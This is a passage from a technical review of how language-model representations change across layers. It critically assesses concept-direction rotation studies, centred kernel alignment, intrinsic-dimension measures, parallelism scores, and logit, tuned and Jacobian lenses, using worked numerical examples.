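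The zone score is also a poor guide to what later layers depend on. Henry reports that ablation had a negligible effect in some high-scoring shallow zones but reduced separation by about 30 per cent in some deep zones with lower scores.

### How far the direction turns

Henry measured rotation for 17 concepts, including sentiment, formality and deception, in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Nearly every concept had 250 contrastive pairs, and each layer's direction was the difference between the two sides' mean activations at the last token of each text. The 493 combinations of concept and model had an average of 2.21 zones. There was one zone in 113 combinations, two in 225, and three or more in 155.

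The entry-exit cosine compares the directions at a zone's first and last layers. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6. Henry ignores the sign, so a complete reversal would count as no movement. The average over all combinations was 0.285, or an angle of 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5 per cent of combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4 per cent. Among the models, GPT-2 had the lowest average (0.103) and Qwen2.5-3B the highest (0.489).

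Sampling noise can look like rotation, because two samples of texts give slightly different directions even at the same layer. To measure this noise, Henry split each concept's pairs in half, computed a direction from each half and compared the two. Their cosine averaged 0.970 over seven models. But Henry checked only the peaks, where the groups are furthest apart. The entry-exit cosine uses the edges of a zone, where estimates are likely to be noisier.

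Noise alone would explain the entry-exit cosine of 0.285 only if the split-half cosine at the entry were about 0.08. This rough estimate assumes that the true direction never moved and that the errors at the two layers were independent. The expected cosine is then about the square root of the product of the layers' split-half cosines, and the one at the exit is 0.970. With a split-half cosine of 0.08, the activations at the entry would barely distinguish the two groups. This is hard to believe at a saddle in the middle of the network, but it is possible at the first layer, where every concept's first zone begins. A low entry-exit cosine in that first zone may mean that the concept had no consistent direction yet at the entry, rather than that its direction turned.

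The average also depends on how finely the method divides the layers. If a direction turns steadily by 10 degrees per layer in one plane, the entry-exit cosine is 0.87 over three steps and 0.17 over eight. Wider zones have lower cosines in Henry's data (r = −0.53). The largest change between neighbouring layers in a zone is almost unrelated to the zone's width. It averages 0.380 (1 minus the cosine), which corresponds to a turn of about 52 degrees. This figure is less sensitive to where the boundaries fall, although picking the largest of several noisy steps inflates it.

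Henry describes the direction as settling at the end of a zone, and tested this by comparing the direction at a zone's last layer with the direction at the next layer. The average cosine was 0.906. But 45 per cent of the zones end at the model's final layer, where the method compares a direction with itself, so the cosine is always 1. Without these zones, the average was 0.828, and only about half of the cosines exceeded 0.85. Nobody has yet tested in this data whether the direction then stays the same up to the output.

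Henry reports cosines but not the length that remains along the old direction, so the results don't show whether a layer adds a new component or instead rotates or removes the old one.

### Rotation that all concepts share

In Oskin's 12-layer models, the concept directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer. One shared rotation per layer predicted this movement with an R² of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for the assumption that the directions had not moved. A single rotation for each pair of layers retained 98 to 99 per cent of this fit on separate sets of inputs.

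In both studies, concept directions move substantially between layers, but it is unclear whether the amounts match. A turn of 29 degrees has a cosine of 0.87. If each layer turned the direction by this much, in a plane unrelated to the previous one, the cosines would multiply to 0.30 over nine steps, close to Henry's average. But in the three 12-layer models that Henry tested, the average change per layer, measured as 1 minus the cosine, was between 0.19 and 0.59, compared with 0.13 for a turn of 29 degrees.

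Henry treats the rotation as a sign that the model is still assembling the concept, but Oskin's result also suggests a different interpretation. If one rotation moves all the concepts together, much of each concept's rotation comes from the layer as a whole, and even a fully formed concept would rotate. A shared rotation also preserves the angles between concepts, so it is compatible with reports that emotion concepts keep a stable arrangement across layers.

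Almost any layer should cause some rotation. Oskin approximates what a layer adds to an activation h by a matrix product, Ah, so the layer outputs (I + A)h. A symmetric A would stretch the set of concept directions without turning it. In the trained models, A was nearly as asymmetric as a random matrix. The norm (overall size) of its antisymmetric part was about 0.68 times that of A, compared with 0.71 for a random matrix.

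Some of Henry's findings point to differences between concepts. Formality and credibility turn the least, and concepts that turn more tend to settle at deeper layers. Across the 17 concepts, the rank correlation between the entry-exit cosine and the depth of settling is −0.75 in 23 of the models. It weakens to −0.54 after adjusting for zone width, and in the full set of 29 models the adjusted correlation is −0.44, which is not statistically significant. Fitting a shared rotation to Henry's models and measuring the movement that remains for each concept would show how much is specific to that concept.

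Oskin also cites a study by Bhattacharya and Kolli, which split the change from each layer to the next into a rotation and a remainder in six instruction-tuned models. The remainder was largest at the last step. They measured whole sets of token activations rather than concept directions, so their result doesn't confirm Henry's figures for individual concepts.

### One representation or several

A concept with two peaks in its separation curve may have two representations, or a single representation whose direction changes between the peaks. Henry compared the directions at the shallow and deep peaks in 34 concept-model pairs. The average cosine similarity for each concept ranged from 0.12 to 0.41. Random directions in these models have cosines of around 0.02, so the two directions are related but far from identical. Some averages come from as few as four models.

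Henry expected the shallow peak to reflect individual words and the deep peak to reflect their meaning in context. If so, the credibility direction at the shallow peak should resemble the input vectors of words such as "reliable" and "dubious". Its cosines with those vectors were about 0.02 at both peaks, the same as for random directions. This was the most direct test of the idea, and it gave no support. It doesn't rule the idea out, because the first few layers may transform information about words before the shallow peak.

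The first version of the paper also described an abrupt transition between two ways of encoding the concept. In a later check, the saddles did not reliably coincide with the layers where the direction changes, and Henry withdrew the claim. This result casts doubt on using saddles to divide the direction's path into parts, because a boundary may fall where the direction barely changes.

Intervening at one zone can show whether a later zone depends on it. Henry tested this in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2-XL and Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the concept's direction after the shallower zones reduced separation at the deepest zone in 37 of 42 cases. This is consistent with the later representation deriving partly from the earlier one, although Henry does not draw this conclusion.

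In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the directions of all zones together reduced the final separation more than the best single removal in 13 of 16 cases, but it never did so in the other two models. This may be because the first removal changes the activations in later layers, so directions computed on unedited activations no longer fit them.

### Does the settling point matter?

If a direction is still turning at the peak, a researcher might do better to wait until it has settled. Henry tested this with directional ablation in all 493 combinations. One procedure took the direction from the end of each zone and removed it at the next layer, or at the final layer if the zone ended there. The other removed the direction found at each zone's peak. The first procedure left less separation at the model's final layer in 341 combinations, or 69 per cent.

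Later ablation has an advantage unrelated to settling, because it leaves the model fewer layers in which to restore the concept. In the deepest zone, ablation takes place at the final layer, where Henry measured the result. The comparison therefore needed a control at matched depth.

Henry has withdrawn the claim that the settling point contributes something of its own, and now attributes most of the settled directions' original advantage to depth. In the latest run of the original control, the settled directions won 361 of 382 comparisons, by an average of 42 percentage points. But that control removed a direction at only one layer, while the procedure it was meant to check did so at 2.57 layers on average and reached much deeper into the network. When Henry used the same number of layers at similar depths, the settled directions won only 263 of 493 comparisons, or 53 per cent, which is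 no better than chance.

Henry also compared ablation at the chosen layers with ablation at randomly selected ones, for 17 concepts in 13 models. Ablation at the chosen layer did better in 169 of the 221 cases, but in GPT-2, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B it did better for only 6 of the 17 concepts.

### What the ablations show about the direction

The choice of direction matters much more than the choice of layer. Removing the concept direction reduced separation by 66.3 per cent on average, compared with 0.07 per cent for a random direction. In each of 472 combinations, removing the concept direction reduced separation more than removing any of the ten random directions. These figures exclude 21 combinations, mostly from GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium, where removing the concept direction did not reduce separation.

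A random direction is a weak baseline here, as it is in steering experiments. Its average squared overlap with any fixed direction in d dimensions is 1/d, or 0.02 per cent for d = 4,096, so the small effect of a random direction mainly reflects the number of dimensions.

The measure is also partly circular, because the separation score's numerator is the distance between the group means and the concept direction is the line that joins them. If the means differ by (3, 0), removing the component along (1, 0) makes the difference zero at that layer, whatever the model does with the concept. Only the effect on later layers is informative. On average, about a third of the separation remained at the final layer. Later layers may have rebuilt it, or the direction from the end of the zone may have poorly matched the layer where Henry removed it.

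Testing the model's output avoids the circularity. Henry reports a pilot experiment that removed a concept direction at one layer and measured the effect on next-token predictions. The effect was specific to that direction in 27 of 28 models, but removing the direction at the peak layer had no more effect than removing it at a matched control layer. The pilot is therefore some evidence that the directions influence the output, but not that the peaks mark the most important layers.

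The approach failed in Gemma-2-2B. Henry found that even at the peaks, directions from the two halves of the data had a cosine of only 0.760. Removing the direction also barely changed a probe's AUROC (0.948 before, 0.95 after), while in GPT-2 it lowered the AUROC from 0.995 to 0.64. In Gemma, the differences between paired texts are spread over many more directions than in other models, and Henry estimates that a stable direction would require about 15 times as many pairs as in GPT-2. More pairs would improve the estimate, but if the concept occupies many directions, removing one will still leave the others.

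### The seven predictions

Henry published seven predictions on a personal website before running the main analysis. With the original seven concepts, the data confirmed none of them.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Ablation works best, relative to the damage it does, in the middle of a zone | Not supported; the best place was after the zone |
| Zones for different concepts appear in a similar order across models | Not supported |
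| More abstract concepts have wider zones | Exploratory; only six concepts, which Henry ranked by abstraction |
| Concepts fade in late layers if their words have similar output vectors | Not testable; assumed one zone per concept |
| Directions align best between models at matching depths | Deferred to later work |
| Shallow peaks reflect words and deep peaks reflect context | Not supported |
| Architecture affects the number of peaks more than model size does | Inconclusive; too few models |

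In a companion study of 17 concepts, Henry rates the first three predictions as partially supported. The predictions are a weaker test than formally preregistered ones because no outside registry recorded them and Henry designed the zone detector partly on the same data.

Several claims also changed or disappeared between the first and second versions. The average number of zones per concept in *The Concept Allocation Zone* fell from 3.4 to 2.20 after Henry rebuilt the data. The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* reported that the advantage of later layers depended on the design of a model's attention blocks. The advantage appeared in 11 of 13 models with one design and 2 of 7 with another, but with more models and some repeated measurements, the counts became 13 of 17 and 6 of 9. The first version also described a rotation threshold for detecting the settling point, but the software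 had never contained that threshold.

### Texts, tokens and metrics

All the rotation and separation results depend on texts that language models wrote. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the pairs for *The Concept Allocation Zone*. *Geometric Evolution Maps* uses pairs from 14 models, filtered for agreement on whether the text expressed the concept. In a check on four models, switching to pairs from several generators moved the peaks by a median of 9.4 per cent of the model's depth, or about three layers in a 32-layer model.

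Thirty-one human raters also found problems that separation scores cannot detect. They rated 180 of the pairs, and 66 per cent of those pairs passed this first check. None of the ten pairs for moral valence passed, because the texts that should have lacked moral content described morally bad behaviour instead. The direction for that concept therefore runs from bad to good, not from neutral to morally loaded. Models separate such opposites easily, so a high separation score is no evidence that the pairs contrast what the researcher intended.

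Wrong labels can leave the rotation almost unchanged. In Henry's original data for exfiltration (the unauthorised transfer of data), about 72 per cent of the pairs had reversed labels. If those pairs were otherwise typical, the difference of means would be 0.28 − 0.72 = −0.44 times the correct one. The direction would point the wrong way at every layer, but the cosines between layers would be about the same. Henry has since corrected the labels.

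Both papers are also limited by measuring activations only at the last token. Suppose a 200-token passage reveals halfway through that its author is lying. The model may represent this at the relevant word by layer 8, but attention may not bring it to the last token until layer 20. The separation curve would then rise at layer 20, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the concept formed there. Henry did not test other positions, but cites work by Zhao and colleagues in which models encoded harmfulness and refusal at different tokens of the same prompt. Measuring the curve at several tokens would help to show whether the concept formed at a given layer or only reached the last token there.

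The amount of rotation also depends on how the researcher defines a concept's direction. Suppose the difference of means is (1, 1) at two layers, but the variance of the second coordinate within each group rises from 1 to 4. The direction found by a logistic-regression probe, which gives less weight to noisy coordinates, would turn by 31 degrees, from (1, 1) to (1, 0.25). The way to read the concept has changed, although the average difference between the two groups of texts has not.

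## Measurements that compare whole layers

Comparing whole layers does not require the researcher to choose a concept first, as probes and separation curves do. The researcher runs n texts through the model and takes one activation per text at each layer, which gives n points per layer. The researcher then measures which texts are close together, how many dimensions the points fill, and how closely their arrangement at one layer resembles their arrangement at another.

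### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced a widely used score for comparing two arrangements, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the activations at one layer, with a row for each text and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold those at another layer. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

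CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number is the cosine between two tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which list the dot product of every text with every other. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no coordinate at one layer correlates with any coordinate at the other.

Suppose that at some layer the first coordinate is 2 for praise and −2 for criticism, and the second is 1 for formal reviews and −1 for casual ones. The four kinds of review then have activations (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). If a later layer rotates the plane by 90 degrees, sending (a, b) to (−b, a), the activations become (−1, 2), (1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2). The nonzero entries are 16 and 4 in XᵀX, 4 and 16 in YᵀY, and −4 and 16 in YᵀX. The score is therefore (16 + 256)/(√272 × √272) = 1.

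But the sentiment direction has moved from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the formality direction from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). Every direction in the plane now has a cosine of 0 with its original direction, because (a, b)·(−b, a) = 0. A sentiment probe from the earlier layer would now measure formality with the sign reversed. CKA cannot detect this change or the shared rotation that Oskin measured.

Researchers can use these measurements to compare networks that share no basis, or whose layers differ in width. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional image networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer of another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, against 45.4 per cent with linear regression and 1.4 to 15.1 per cent with several forms of canonical correlation analysis.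 In the same test on transformers, every method had some success, and linear CKA was not the best.

Some of the rival scores ignore every invertible linear change, including stretching. Kornblith and colleagues prove that such a score is the same for all arrangements of the activations if there are at least as many coordinates as texts, because an invertible map can then generally turn any arrangement into any other. With 4,096 coordinates, a researcher would need more than 4,096 texts before the score could distinguish anything.

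### Large directions, outliers and small samples

CKA weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it. Suppose one coordinate tracks the length of a text, with a variance of 100, and another tracks sentiment, with a variance of 1. If the next layer keeps the length coordinate but replaces sentiment with an unrelated pattern of the same variance, the score is 100²/(100² + 1²) = 0.9999. If it keeps sentiment and replaces length, the score is 0.0001. Kornblith and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that separately trained networks agree on their largest components. That is a good reason when the aim is to match networks, but a concept can affect the output while accounting for very little variance.

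A single unusual text can dominate in the same way. If one activation out of 100 is a hundred times longer than the rest at both layers, it accounts for nearly all of both tables, and the score stays above 0.99 even if the other 99 texts are shuffled. Small samples also inflate the score. Two unrelated sets of 100 random vectors, spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, have an expected score of about 0.98, because the vectors in each set are nearly perpendicular to each other and nearly equal in length.

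There are several ways to correct centered kernel alignment. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses its bias. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula for a variant by Huh and colleagues, which counts only pairs of texts that are among each other's nearest neighbours at both layers. An isolated outlier has little influence on this variant, provided the sum leaves out each text's product with itself.

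*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) compares layers using ranks instead of distances. For each of N texts, the method finds the nearest neighbour at layer A and looks up its rank among the text's neighbours at layer B. The score, called information imbalance, is the average rank multiplied by 2/N. It is near 0 if nearest neighbours stay close and near 1 if layer A gives no information about layer B. Each text contributes one rank, so no outlier can dominate the average. Swapping A and B can change the score, because one layer may predict the other's neighbours better than the reverse. Cheng and colleagues treat a score below 0.1 as a sign that one layer contains most of another's information. With their samples of 10,000 texts, however, a score of 0.1 corresponds to an average rank of 500.

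Both the rank score and the neighbour-based variant still use ordinary distances to find neighbours, so a coordinate with a very large variance still determines which texts count as close.

### Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of activations is the smallest number of coordinates that can specify any point in the set with little loss. Activations on a circle, such as those for the days of the week, have an intrinsic dimension of 1 because an angle specifies each point, even though the circle spans two directions. A winding curve could span hundreds of directions and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1. An intrinsic dimension of 20 therefore doesn't mean that 20 concept directions would describe the layer.

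Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, estimate the intrinsic dimension d from each point's distances r₁ and r₂ to its two nearest neighbours. If points are evenly dense in d dimensions, the number within a distance r grows as r^d, so the chance that the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first is x^(−d). For x = 2, this chance is a half in one dimension, a quarter in two, and about one in a million in twenty. The maximum-likelihood estimate of d is 1 divided by the average of ln(r₂/r₁) over all points. If the second neighbour is always 5 per cent farther away than the first, the estimate is 1/0.049, or about 20.

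The estimated dimension depends on the distances used to measure it. Points scattered slightly around a curve seem to fill several dimensions at very short distances, and the curve's bends distort the estimate at long ones. Cheng and colleagues therefore use more distant neighbours, comparing each point's distance to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with its distance to the k-th. They increase k until the estimate levels off, which they judge by eye.

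Oskin instead uses a linear measure, the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. For the circle, this ratio is 2. In his small language models, it falls to about 10 in the middle layers and exceeds 70 in the last layer, so a claim about where a model "compresses" its input needs to specify the measure.

### The rise and fall across depth

Valeriani and colleagues found that intrinsic dimension rises and then falls in transformers trained on protein sequences and on images. In three protein models, it peaked within the first third of the layers, at about 20, 25 and 32 in order of model size. It then dropped to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the network, and rose again at the end, where the model has to reconstruct missing parts of its input. During the peak, adjacent layers shared only about half of each protein's nearest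 neighbours. On the plateau, adjacent layers in the larger models shared over 90 per cent. In the image models, intrinsic dimension also peaked early but dropped only to about 22, and the larger models had a second, shallower peak.

Cheng and colleagues looked for the same profile in five language models with about 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used the last token's activation from 20-word passages. The intrinsic dimension was in the tens throughout, although the activations have 4,096 dimensions. In four of the models, the main peak began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. Shuffling the words flattened the peak and untrained models had none, so the peak depends on both training and the structure of the text.

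The two studies disagree about where meaning appears. Valeriani and colleagues averaged activations over all tokens and found that points of the same class become neighbours after the peak, as the dimension falls. Cheng and colleagues used one token's activations and found that classifiers for grammar, coherence and film-review sentiment approach their best accuracy during the peak. Both results could be right. A classifier can pick out sentiment as soon as it lies along any direction, but texts with the same sentiment become neighbours only once that direction accounts for much of the distance between them.

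In Cheng and colleagues' data, models whose peak began earlier also predicted text better, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the average prediction error. But the 15 data points come from five models, each tested on three collections of text, so the effective sample is closer to five. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reported peaks of about 19 to 22 in six models whose activations have between 768 and 2,048 coordinates, so the peak did not grow with the width of the model.

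### Why middle layers often give better features

In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested which layer's activations are most useful for other tasks, using every layer of several models and 32 standard tasks that involve classifying, clustering or reranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, and the average gain was between 2 and 16 per cent depending on the model. The best layer was often near the middle. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) reviews studies that compare models with recordings of brain activity, where the match also often peaks in the middle or later layers rather than the last.

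To explain the advantage, Skean and colleagues measured how widely a prompt's tokens spread at each layer. They take the eigenvalues of the table of dot products between the tokens' activations, divide them by their sum to get shares p, and compute the entropy −Σ p ln p. The entropy is 0.69 for two equal shares and 0.06 for shares of 0.99 and 0.01. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next token, the entropy dips in the middle layers, and dips further in larger models. Skean and colleagues interpret the dip as compression that discards noise and keeps what matters.

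Their own comparisons show that this explanation is incomplete. BERT, which sees the whole text at once, has high entropy at every layer, and Mamba, which isn't a transformer, has a fairly flat entropy curve, yet both do best at an intermediate layer. Four image models that don't predict patches in sequence improved all the way to the last layer, while one that does had the entropy dip and did best at an intermediate layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-patch or next-token training causes the dip, but BERT shows that a language model can do best at an intermediate layer without the dip. They also suggest that the last layer is too specialised for the training task, which fits BERT's results better.

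The entropy can also fall when the model discards nothing. If two directions have equal eigenvalues and a layer adds a third whose eigenvalue is 98 per cent of the total, the entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.11, although the original two are intact. The entropy also depends on the prompt. In tests on Pythia-410M, repeating tokens sharply lowered it in the middle layers, and random tokens raised it in the first few. A curve from one set of prompts therefore describes the model only on those prompts. Skean and colleagues report strong correlations between their measures and task performance across the layers of Pythia-410M, but any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to correlate.

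### Parallel directions and inference

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) relates the arrangement of a model's activations to its behaviour. In the task, a model sees one of four nonsense words, answers "left" or "right", and is told whether it was correct. Occasionally, the correct answers for all four words reverse without warning. A model that infers the reversal from one mistake can answer correctly for words it hasn't yet seen under the new rule. Zeng and Wang ran 30 sessions with each of 11 Llama and Qwen models and counted inference as present if accuracy on the first such word was significantly above chance.

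Two scores describe how the model represents the current rule, or context. The *parallelism score* measures how consistently switching context moves activations in the same direction. Zeng and Wang group the trials into eight conditions by context, response and reward, pair each condition in one context with a condition in the other, and average the cosines between the four difference vectors. They report the highest average over all possible pairings. *Cross-condition generalisation* is the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to distinguish the two contexts using three conditions from each, and tested on the remaining condition from each.

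A concept can be perfectly decodable and still score badly on both measures. Suppose the word "baf" has the activations (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0) in the two contexts, and "teq" has (0, 0, 5) and (0, 1, 5). A classifier trained on all four points can separate the contexts by adding the first two coordinates. But the differences between contexts, (1, 0, 0) for "baf" and (0, 1, 0) for "teq", are perpendicular, so the parallelism score is 0. A classifier trained only on "baf" uses the first coordinate, which is 0 for "teq" in both contexts, so it gets "teq" right half the time. If the second activation of "teq" were (1, 0, 5) instead, the parallelism score would be 1 and the classifier would get "teq" right in both contexts. The linear representation hypothesis predicts this parallel arrangement. Rotating all of a layer's activations together doesn't change the parallelism score, so high scores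 at two layers don't imply that the layers share a context direction.

Cross-condition generalisation for context averaged 0.67 across the layers when inference was present and 0.58 when it was absent. Parallelism averaged 0.55 with inference and 0.47 without it. The difference was clearest in the top third of the layers, where generalisation was 0.155 higher with inference and parallelism was 0.064 higher. The word's identity could be decoded almost perfectly at every layer, with or without inference.

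| Third of the layers | Context decoding, inference absent | Context decoding, inference present | Accuracy gained by training for parallel directions there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0.346 | 0.449 | 0.048 (not significant) |
| Middle | 0.708 | 0.711 | 0.166 |
| Higher | 0.701 | 0.881 | 0.206 |

The decoding scores in the lower layers are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so their rise from 0.346 to 0.449 is poor evidence that those layers hold more information about context. Larger models also inferred the reversal more often, and Zeng and Wang pooled the sessions of all the models, so part of the difference may come from model size rather than inference. A comparison within the successful sessions is less open to this objection. In those sessions, the context geometry was weaker on trials that the model got wrong.

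Zeng and Wang then fine-tuned the models on examples of the task, which raised the share of sessions with inference from 16.2 to 76.1 per cent and parallelism from 0.48 to 0.64. Because fine-tuning also changes much else, they separately trained models only to make the difference vectors parallel, without training them to predict answers. This raised the share to 43.2 per cent. The last column of the table gives the gain on the first inference trial when they applied this second kind of training to one third of the layers at a time. The training worked well in the middle layers, where context decoding had hardly differed between sessions with and without inference, so the observed profile did not predict where intervening would help.

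Training used each trial's true context label to choose which activations to compare. The models may therefore have improved because they learned to distinguish the contexts from these labels, rather than because the directions became parallel. A control could use the same labels to make the contexts separable without making their differences parallel.

### What these measures can support

Cross-condition generalisation is stronger evidence of decodability than an ordinary probe, because the classifier has to work on conditions absent from its training. The task scores in *Layer by Layer* are also evidence of decodability. CKA and intrinsic dimension are not, because neither uses labels.

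CKA can support the limited claim that the main arrangement of these texts persists between two layers. It gives no evidence that a concept's direction stays the same, or that a concept with little variance is still represented at all. Nor does a high score show that the later representation derives from the earlier one, since separately trained networks can also score highly. Within one model, the skip connection alone produces high scores if each layer adds little to the residual stream. Kornblith and colleagues found that in an image network with skip connections, the running totals resembled one another while the activations inside the blocks did not.

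Testing for sufficiency and use requires an intervention. Cheng and colleagues leave this to future work and propose removing layers or limiting their dimension. Oskin has since changed the dimension in his own small models by adding a training penalty that pushed every layer towards the final prediction. He reports that this cut the participation ratio in the layers before the answer forms from about 25 to 14, while perplexity and scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the normal range. Only six of the fifteen training runs produced usable models, and the participation ratio is not the quantity Cheng and colleagues measured. Still, a model can lose nearly half its effective dimensions by this measure without its scores on those benchmarks falling below the normal range.

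## Reading intermediate layers through their effect on the output

A lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of the model's whole vocabulary, so a researcher may find "Mars" at the top of the list without having looked for planets. A probe detects only the concept its trainer chose, and CKA and intrinsic dimension describe how a layer arranges its activations without identifying any concept. Three lenses produce such rankings, using different assumptions about what the remaining layers would do to the activation.

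### Three lenses on one activation

The logit lens ignores the remaining layers. It applies the model's last step directly to the activation h_l at layer l:

softmax(W_U norm(h_l))

Here W_U is the output matrix, which has a row γ(w) for each token w, and norm is the final normalisation. The lens works fairly well near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change the activation. It fails at earlier layers if the concept's direction rotates between there and the output.

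The tuned lens first applies a matrix A_l and adds a vector b_l:

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

Researchers train A_l and b_l separately for each layer, so that the result comes as close as possible to the model's own final prediction.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, replace the trained map with an average of Jacobians. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is

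J_l = E[∂h_(final,t′)/∂h_(l,t)]

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l))

For a single text, the derivative is the product of layer matrices that describes how adding a small vector affects later layers. The average E runs over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, every token position t, and every position t′ from t onwards, so it includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one.

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of expert responses published by Anthropic. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gives an example of why later tokens matter. A model reading "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although the next word is unlikely to be "basketball". Nanda also points out that in the quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to the current token did only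 slightly better than the logit lens.

A small calculation shows how the three lenses can disagree. Suppose activations have three coordinates, which at the final layer stand for "Mars", "red" and the meaningless fragment "vah". At a middle layer, the model instead represents Mars along the third coordinate, with a strength x that is 5 on this prompt and 0 on texts unrelated to Mars. Later layers move x to the first coordinate and, if x exceeds 3, also write 4(x − 3) into the second. The activation (0, 0, 5) therefore becomes (5, 8, 0), and the model answers "red".

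The logit lens reads (0, 0, 5) directly and returns "vah". The tuned lens has learned to map (0, 0, 5) to (5, 8, 0), so it returns "red". The J-lens uses derivatives averaged over texts. A small increase in x always raises the first coordinate by the same amount, but it raises the second only in texts where x already exceeds 3. If x exceeds 3 in one text in 100, the average derivatives are 1 and 0.04, so J_l h_l = (5, 0.2, 0) and the J-lens returns "Mars".

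Gurnee and colleagues found the same pattern in a real model, on a prompt that requires identifying Mars to answer "red". They number layers as percentages of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. The logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, and "Mars" and then "red" above it. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red".

Nanda explains the tuned lens's behaviour by saying that regression also captures what the model usually goes on to compute, while an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger further processing. Averaging also matters, since in the example a small increase does raise "red" in any text where x is already above 3. The average effect is almost zero only because such texts are rare.

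The three lenses also differed in how well they recovered known intermediate concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens did best on all six sets of prompts, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two, including the multi-step questions. The tuned lens came last on this task but was the best of the three at predicting the model's next token, where the J-lens was generally the worst. In the early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in predicting the next token came from b_l, which favours the same likely words whatever the activation.

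### A vector for each word at each layer

Apart from normalisation, the J-lens score for a word w is the dot product of h_l with the vector v_w = J_lᵀγ(w). The lens therefore gives a vector for every token in the vocabulary at every layer, and a researcher can project activations onto it, add it or remove it, as in a single-direction experiment. The lens is also a form of cross-layer analysis, because the vector depends on how all the later layers process an activation. To follow "spider" from layer 40 to layer 80, a researcher can use each layer's own vector without assuming that the direction stays the same.

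A word's lens vector changes across layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared each word's lens vector with its row in the output matrix. The average cosine similarity was near 0 in the first third of the network, rose to about 0.7 over the next 20 per cent of the depth, and approached 1 at the end. Adding either the layer 40 or the layer 80 vector for "spider" makes the word more likely, but this shared effect doesn't establish that the representation at layer 80 derives from the one at layer 40.

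Lens vectors are reading directions, which generally differ from steering directions, so only experiments can show whether they also work for steering.

### The J-space and its size

A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so combinations of lens vectors can in general produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit the number of vectors in a combination. They define the *J-space* at a layer as all points of the form

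a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_k v_k

where the v's are any k lens vectors, no coefficient is negative, and k is usually at most 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest such point, and the rest is the remainder. Suppose k is 1 and the lens vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The J-space then consists of three rays. For the activation (3, 1), the nearest point on any of them is (3, 0), so the remainder is (0, 1).

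The J-space is thus neither a single direction nor a subspace. Its boundary depends on k, and Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of k somewhat arbitrary. In practice, they find the combination with a step-by-step search, which may miss the best one.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic used for most of the experiments, lens vectors fit the activations barely better than random vectors in the first third of the layers. From about layer 38, around 25 lens vectors at a time fit better than random ones, but the extra variance they explain never exceeds 10 per cent. Above about layer 92, the readings mostly give the next token.

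Twenty-five active vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. While the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of those it had read were among the top 25 readings, counting all layers from 38 to 92, and only one or two were at a single layer. With a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared once the model had read the first few, including those it had not yet reached. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had suspected such redundancy in their commentary, where they noted that 25 was high compared with human working memory.

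The early layers might hold concepts that the lens can't read. To look for a boundary without the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the input vector for a country's name with a weighted mixture of two countries' vectors, using 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the activations for the two unmixed names. As they changed the mixture, the activation moved gradually along this line in the early layers, but from about layer 38 it stayed near one end and then jumped to the other. Something in the model therefore changes at about this depth, but this doesn't show that the earlier layers lack concepts, and Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

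Within the middle layers, the lens can show the order of the steps in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires 21, then 42, then 49. In the lens, 21 reached first place at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked these depths by adding difference-of-means vectors, computed from prompts with different intermediate results. The vector that changed 21 to another number altered the answer when added around layer 71, and the vector for 42 did so around layer 79. The lens and the difference of means are separate methods, so their agreement is good evidence that the lens located the steps correctly.

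### Changing a spider into an ant

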